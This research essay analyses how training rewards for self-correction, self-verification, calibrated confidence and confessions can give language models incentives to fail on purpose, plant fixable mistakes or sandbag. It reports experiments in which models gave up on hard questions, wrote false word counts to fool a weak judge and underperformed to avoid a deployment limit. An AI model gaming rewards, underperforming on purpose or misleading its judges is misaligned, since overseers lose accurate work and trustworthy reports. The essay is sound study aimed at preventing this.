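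Training can also make first answers less accurate as a side effect. Cho and colleagues' version with fixed first answers roughly halved Qwen's first-answer accuracy on the 439 ODEX problems, from 21.2% to 10.9%. Qwen's second-answer accuracy was 24.6%. On HumanEval, Llama's first-answer accuracy fell from 15.2% to 8.5%. SCoRe's stage one lowered the small Gemma model's first-answer accuracy on a set of reworded maths problems from 21.4% to 17.5%, despite a penalty meant to keep first answers from changing. That penalty applies only to the training questions. Stage two, which rewards first answers, raised the figure to 23.4%.

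A sharp drop in the accuracy of first answers followed by easy recovery does not prove that a model has learned to plant mistakes. Qwen shows this pattern on ODEX, where it fails first and then fixes many of its errors, but the first answers in its training were fixed text, so the reward could not have taught it to fail. It may have become less likely to write correct code at the first prompt while still doing so at the second. A developer needs to know how the training assigned credit before concluding that a model plants mistakes.

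Unlike an incentive to make errors, these side effects don't systematically favour mistakes the model can fix, and they don't necessarily grow as the model gets better at fixing them. Rewarding first answers on their own score, as SCoRe does in stage two, should usually correct the side effects.

Rewarding each attempt separately also requires a clear boundary between them. The boundary is easy to draw when the model answers, receives an instruction and answers again, but harder when a reasoning model drafts and revises within one chain of thought. Kumar and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes corrected itself within a single attempt. In one second attempt, it concluded that a minimum didn't exist, wrote that it had made an error, and then found the correct value, 9.

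SCoRe gives every word of an attempt the same reward, so the error in that example received as much as the correction. This does no harm while the reward depends only on the attempt's final answer, because such a reward neither favours nor discourages making an error and then fixing it. If a designer also added a bonus for corrections inside the chain of thought, the model could insert an error a few lines before fixing it, and training would reward both unless the designer could mark where the error ended and the correction began.

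## Rewards for spotting, admitting or displaying an error

A model can earn more reward by getting an answer wrong even when it isn't rewarded for fixing the mistake. Some training methods reward a model for judging its own answer, stating how confident it is, or reporting what it did wrong. A deliberately wrong answer makes all three easier, because the model can be sure the answer is wrong.

### When a wrong answer is the easiest to judge

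Suppose a model answers a question and then gives a verdict on its answer, "right" or "wrong". It earns w_a for a right answer and w_v for a right verdict. If p is the chance that its answer is right and v the chance that its verdict is right, an honest attempt earns an average of

w_a × p + w_v × v.

A model that writes nonsense and calls it wrong earns nothing for the answer but always earns w_v for the verdict. Failing on purpose therefore pays when

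w_v(1 − v) > w_a × p.

The left side is the reward the model gains by being certain of its verdict, and the right side is the reward it gives up by not trying to answer. Take a hard question that the model gets right 20% of the time and judges correctly 80% of the time. With w_a = 1 and w_v = 2, an honest attempt earns 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8 and a deliberate failure earns 2.0. With the weights swapped, an honest attempt earns 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and a deliberate failure earns 1.0.

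A verdict reward favours failure on questions the model would probably get wrong anyway, because failing them loses little reward. The model then stops trying on hard questions, so training has no rare successes to reinforce. A correction bonus, by contrast, mostly harms performance on questions within the model's ability, because it favours mistakes the model can fix.

Making w_a at least as large as w_v removes the incentive, as long as the model's verdicts are right at least as often as if it always said "wrong". Always saying "wrong" gives the right verdict with probability 1 − p. If v is at least 1 − p, then 1 − v is at most p. The gain, w_v(1 − v), is therefore at most w_v × p, which is no more than the loss, w_a × p.

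Overconfident models may not meet that condition. A model that labels every answer correct has v = p. With both weights at 1, it earns 2p on average, which is less than the 1 point for a deliberate failure when p is below one half.

### Equal weights for answers and verdicts

In the first stage of training, Han and colleagues give the model 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a right verdict on that answer, and 0.1 for correct formatting. They use the total to train both the answer and the verdict, so the reward for a right verdict also reinforces the answer that came before it.

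The table compares each model before and after this stage, averaged over five sets of maths problems. The last column adds the first two figures to estimate what an honest attempt earns, leaving out the formatting reward. A deliberate failure with the verdict "wrong" would earn 1.00. (These totals are arithmetic on the published results. They use the accuracy of final answers, which can differ slightly from that of first answers.)

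| Model | Right answers | Right verdicts | Honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% → 36.8% | 71.7% → 87.1% | 1.03 → 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.4% → 25.9% | 65.6% → 88.2% | 0.89 → 1.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.2% → 22.3% | 63.7% → 86.7% | 0.83 → 1.09 |

At the start of the stage, the two weaker models would have earned more on these problems by failing on purpose. Their verdicts were less accurate than if they had always said "wrong". But their answers improved during training, and by the end an honest attempt earned more than a failure for all three models.

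A likely reason is that the models had a better way to raise their reward. With equal weights, a model that keeps trying to answer correctly but always labels its answers "wrong" earns p + (1 − p) = 1, the same as one that fails on purpose. An overconfident model can therefore gain as much by changing its verdicts as by giving up on its answers, and it can gain more if it then learns to recognise some of its right answers.

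The verdicts did become harsher: the share of right answers that the models accepted fell from 84% to 76% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 81% to 65% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 78% to 55% for Llama. These averages are rough because two of the five test sets contain very few problems that the models can solve. But if a model often rejects right answers, planting mistakes could increase its reward in Han and colleagues' second stage, as calculated earlier.

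### A larger weight on the proof

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek put more weight on the answer. Their model writes a mathematical proof, then an analysis that lists the proof's flaws and gives it a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. A separate language model, trained as a verifier, scores the proof on the same scale. In the reward, the verifier's score has a weight of 0.76 and the self-analysis has a weight of 0.24.

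To calculate the reward for the self-analysis, subtract the gap between the two scores from 1, then multiply the result by a grade for whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. The table shows the total reward when that grade is 1, again calculated from the formula.

| Verifier's score | Model gives itself 1 | Gives itself 0.5 | Gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
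| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The model always earns more for a better proof than for a worse one, however accurately it judges them. Even with a worthless analysis, it earns 0.76 for a complete proof and 0.38 for a half-right one. It can earn at most 0.24 for a failed proof.

The model doesn't know in advance whether its proof will succeed, though, so deliberate failure can still be attractive on a hard problem. If a model always gives itself full marks, and its proof is complete with probability p and worthless otherwise, it earns p on average. Failing on purpose and admitting it would earn 0.24, which is more whenever p is below 0.24. With equal weights, failing on purpose would earn more whenever p is below 0.5.

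Shao and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in DeepSeek's model before the self-analysis training. The model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. But as in Han and colleagues' first stage, the model gains more by rating its work more modestly than by failing. If it tries its best and then gives itself 0, it earns 0.24 + 0.52p, which is always more than it would earn by giving up.

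The grade for listed flaws is meant to stop a model from earning full marks for its analysis by guessing the right score and inventing the flaws. It wouldn't stop a model from planting a flaw, because a planted flaw is real and easy to describe.

The trained model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, when it could generate and check many proofs. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. These results make it unlikely that the model often gave up, but they come from the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the choice of weights.

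### Stated confidence

A developer may also ask the model to give its verdict as a number, the probability that its answer is right, and reward it for being calibrated, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Developers usually do this with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

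A proper scoring rule used as the only reward can favor an answer that is certain to be wrong over one that might be right. Under the Brier score, an honest, calibrated model with a 50% chance of being right loses 0.25 points on average, while a model that gives a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence loses nothing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add 1 point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. If a calibrated model is right with probability p, its average reward is

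p − [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = p − p(1 − p) = p².

If the model states its true probability p of being right, its expected reward rises with p and is never below the 0 points for an answer certain to be wrong. The paper proves that stating the true probability maximises the expected reward for any given answer, and that among answers with calibrated confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most on average.

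The second property doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic penalty, a common alternative, adds ln(q) to the reward for a right answer at stated confidence q and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. At p = 0.1, a calibrated model earns 1 + ln(0.1) = −1.30 when it is right and ln(0.9) = −0.11 when it is wrong, or about −0.23 on average. It would earn more, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

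The table gives the average reward of a calibrated model under four rules. Certain failure earns 0 under all of them.

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty only | 1 point, minus Brier | 1 point, minus twice Brier | 1 point, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
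| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

### Why the Brier score is safe

The general condition behind the theorem is that a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. Suppose a calibrated model becomes slightly more likely to be right. Its stated confidence should rise too, but that adjustment barely changes the average reward, because the old confidence was already nearly the best one. The average changes mainly because the model earns the reward for a right answer slightly more often and the reward for a wrong one slightly less often, so it rises only if the right answer earns more.

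If a right answer earns 1 point and the Brier score is subtracted as a penalty, a right answer with stated confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The difference is 2q, so a right answer never earns less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, a right answer earns less than a wrong one at any stated confidence below about 27%. A larger reward for right answers lowers that threshold but can't remove it, because the penalty for a right answer grows without bound as the stated confidence approaches zero.

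*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to cases where the reward for a right answer depends on the stated confidence. It connects the theorem to a quiz from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point, skipping earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The designer chooses the threshold t; at t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering has a higher expected score than skipping only if the chance of being right is above t.

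Stating a confidence of 60% is then like entering every quiz with a threshold below 60% and skipping the rest. A calibrated model enters only the quizzes where its expected reward is positive, so its average reward can't be negative. A model that is certain to fail can do no better than skip them all and earn 0. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted combination of these quizzes, plus a constant for right answers and a constant for wrong answers, with the first at least as large as the second. Damani and colleagues' reward is a combination that gives more weight to quizzes with low thresholds.

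### Models that give up on hard questions

Damani and colleagues tested the exploit on a toy task designed to leave the model very unsure. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could instead answer −1 with a confidence of 0. Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly when trained with the Brier score. When trained with the logarithmic penalty, it answered −1 almost every time, so its accuracy fell to zero while its measured calibration was perfect.

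The same penalty did much less harm on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5% with the penalty, 62.1% with the Brier score and 63.0% with a reward for right answers only. Damani and colleagues saw no sign of the exploit there and suggest that the exploit depends on the data and model size.

Tan and colleagues did find it on realistic data. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, which makes a question harder if the missing paragraphs were relevant. The table gives its accuracy on those questions by difficulty, and on the easiest part of DeepMath, a set of maths problems. The second column shows the chance of success below which a calibrated model would earn more by failing. (The 1.3% is calculated from their formula.)

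| Reward | Failing pays below | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Same, minus Brier | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Same, minus twice Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Same, logarithmic penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Same, logarithmic penalty × 0.19 | 1.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
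| Brier penalty only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results on HotpotQA follow the theory closely. With a penalty of twice the Brier score, accuracy fell by 16% of its original value on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, where the model had the least reward to lose by giving up. By the end of training it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This is good evidence that a model can learn to fail because of its reward, even when it isn't rewarded for corrections. This kind of failure is also easier to notice than a planted mistake, since "Unknown" doesn't look like a correct answer.

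The collapse on DeepMath goes further than the theory predicts. A model that answers more than half of the easy problems correctly should still gain from answering many of them, even with the Brier score doubled. Overconfidence early in training may explain this. Under this rule, a model that always states 100% confidence earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 2 for a wrong one, so it does better to give up on any question it would get right less than two thirds of the time. It may then learn to give up before it learns to state its confidence accurately.

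The theorem compares only calibrated answers, so a reward it counts as safe can still favor deliberate failure when a model is overconfident. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, the ordinary Brier penalty is subtracted, and the model states 100% confidence whenever it tries to answer correctly. If its chance of being right is p, it earns 2p − 1 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, which is more whenever p is below 50%. But the model would gain even more by trying to answer correctly and lowering its stated confidence to p, and in Tan and colleagues' experiments accuracy stayed close to normal.

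One of their other safe rewards did much worse on DeepMath. It gave the model q points for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Accuracy on the easy problems was 33.1%, 20 percentage points lower than with a reward for right answers only. The penalty for a confident wrong answer has no limit, so a model that always stated 99% would earn more by failing on any question it answered correctly less than 78.5% of the time. That could explain the drop, although other problems in training could too.

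A designer who wants to keep the logarithmic penalty can weaken it and limit the range of stated confidence. Tan and colleagues propose a lower limit of 1/203 on confidence when the penalty has a weight of 0.19. At that limit, right and wrong answers receive the same reward, and above it the right answer always receives more.

Designers could also apply the calibration penalty only to the words that state the model's confidence. The answer would then earn reward only for being right, so the model would gain nothing by giving one that is sure to be wrong. The same separation of credit keeps a correction bonus from rewarding the first attempt, and OpenAI uses it when training models to admit misbehaviour.

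### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report, called a confession, on its own answer. A system message triggers the confession after the answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only on honesty.

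OpenAI rewards the model's answer and its confession separately. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so the model has no incentive to hide it. The reward for an honest confession doesn't count towards the answer, which avoids encouraging the model to misbehave in order to have something to confess.

If the rewards were added together, the confession could encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a more blatant and intentional violation should be easier to confess convincingly, because the model can produce evidence of it. A subtle violation, or an answer that follows some instructions but may have missed others, is harder to report accurately. A model could therefore gain by openly breaking an instruction and then admitting it, just as a model rewarded for accurate verdicts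 on its own work gains by writing nonsense and calling it wrong. This is an inference from the incentives, and OpenAI did not test it.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

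In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge that scored both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put false word counts in brackets after its sentences, which led the judge to accept the sentences. Its confessions still became more honest during training, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

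Barak and colleagues explain this by pointing out that admitting a failure is usually much easier than solving the original problem, and that the judge only has to check the violation the model reports. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. For the answer, trying to trick the judge then earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model could again trick the judge half of the time, but honesty earns more if an honest admission convinces the judge more than half of the time.

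A later, improved training run changed the confessions mainly when the model had misbehaved. In those cases, the model became more likely to state that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say only that it was unsure. When it had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate before training, so they changed little.

### Would a confession reveal a planted mistake?

Confessions could help developers find planted mistakes, but the published results give reasons to doubt it. On one test, confessions seemed to get worse with training. The test measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases that counted as missed confessions, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases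 borderline. To find planted mistakes, however, developers need the model to admit that the mistake was deliberate, since the verifier already shows them that the first answer was wrong.

A model may also be unable to report a planted mistake as deliberate, because it can learn to plant mistakes without ever reasoning about the bonus. OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess, it was almost always confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its error. If planting mistakes became a habit, the model might not be able to tell them from ordinary ones.

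The confession's format also limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer developers' questions honestly but not raise problems they didn't think to ask about. To look for planted mistakes, a developer would probably have to instruct the model to give its best answer on the first attempt, so that the confession has to assess whether it did. The chain of thought has no fixed format. When Barak and colleagues gave confessions to an automated monitor, it often did worse than a monitor that read the chain of thought, although confessions sometimes improved its results.

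Separate rewards also don't fully separate the confession from the answer, because the same network writes both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) addresses this by using added LoRA parameters for honest reporting and turning them off while the model writes its main answer, so training them can't change that answer. Confession training, which updates the shared weights, could in theory make the main answers worse. However, Barak and colleagues suggest that sharing all the weights could give the model better access to its reasons for the original answer, though they haven't yet measured how much this helps.

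### Reward models that may prefer visible corrections

Developers could also create a correction bonus by accident. Many tasks have no reference answer, so they train a reward model to predict how people would rate a response. If raters prefer responses that openly catch and fix an error, perhaps because these look careful, the reward model may learn to score such responses higher.

There is little direct evidence for this preference, and there seem to be no published measurements of its size. The closest case here is the false word counts in OpenAI's experiment, which made the sentences look checked and earned credit from the judge. They show that a learned judge can reward the appearance of care, although the model was displaying compliance rather than a correction.

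A reward model usually scores the whole response at once, so even a small preference for corrections could also reinforce the mistakes that come before them. GRPO could amplify that preference into a strong training signal, as with other small bonuses.

When Shao and colleagues added a check for invented flaws to the training of their verifier, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as graded by the model that performs the check, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. A similar check could stop a reward model from giving credit for correcting an error that was never there. It would still let through a mistake made on purpose to be corrected, because both the error and the fix are real.

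A developer could test whether a reward model prefers responses that correct an error by writing pairs that reach the same answer equally clearly, where only one response makes an error and corrects it. The two responses should be similar in length, in case the reward model favours longer ones. If the responses with corrections score higher on average, the difference is an unintended correction bonus. The developer could remove this bonus by showing the reward model only the final version of each answer, provided that the final version can be separated from the drafts.
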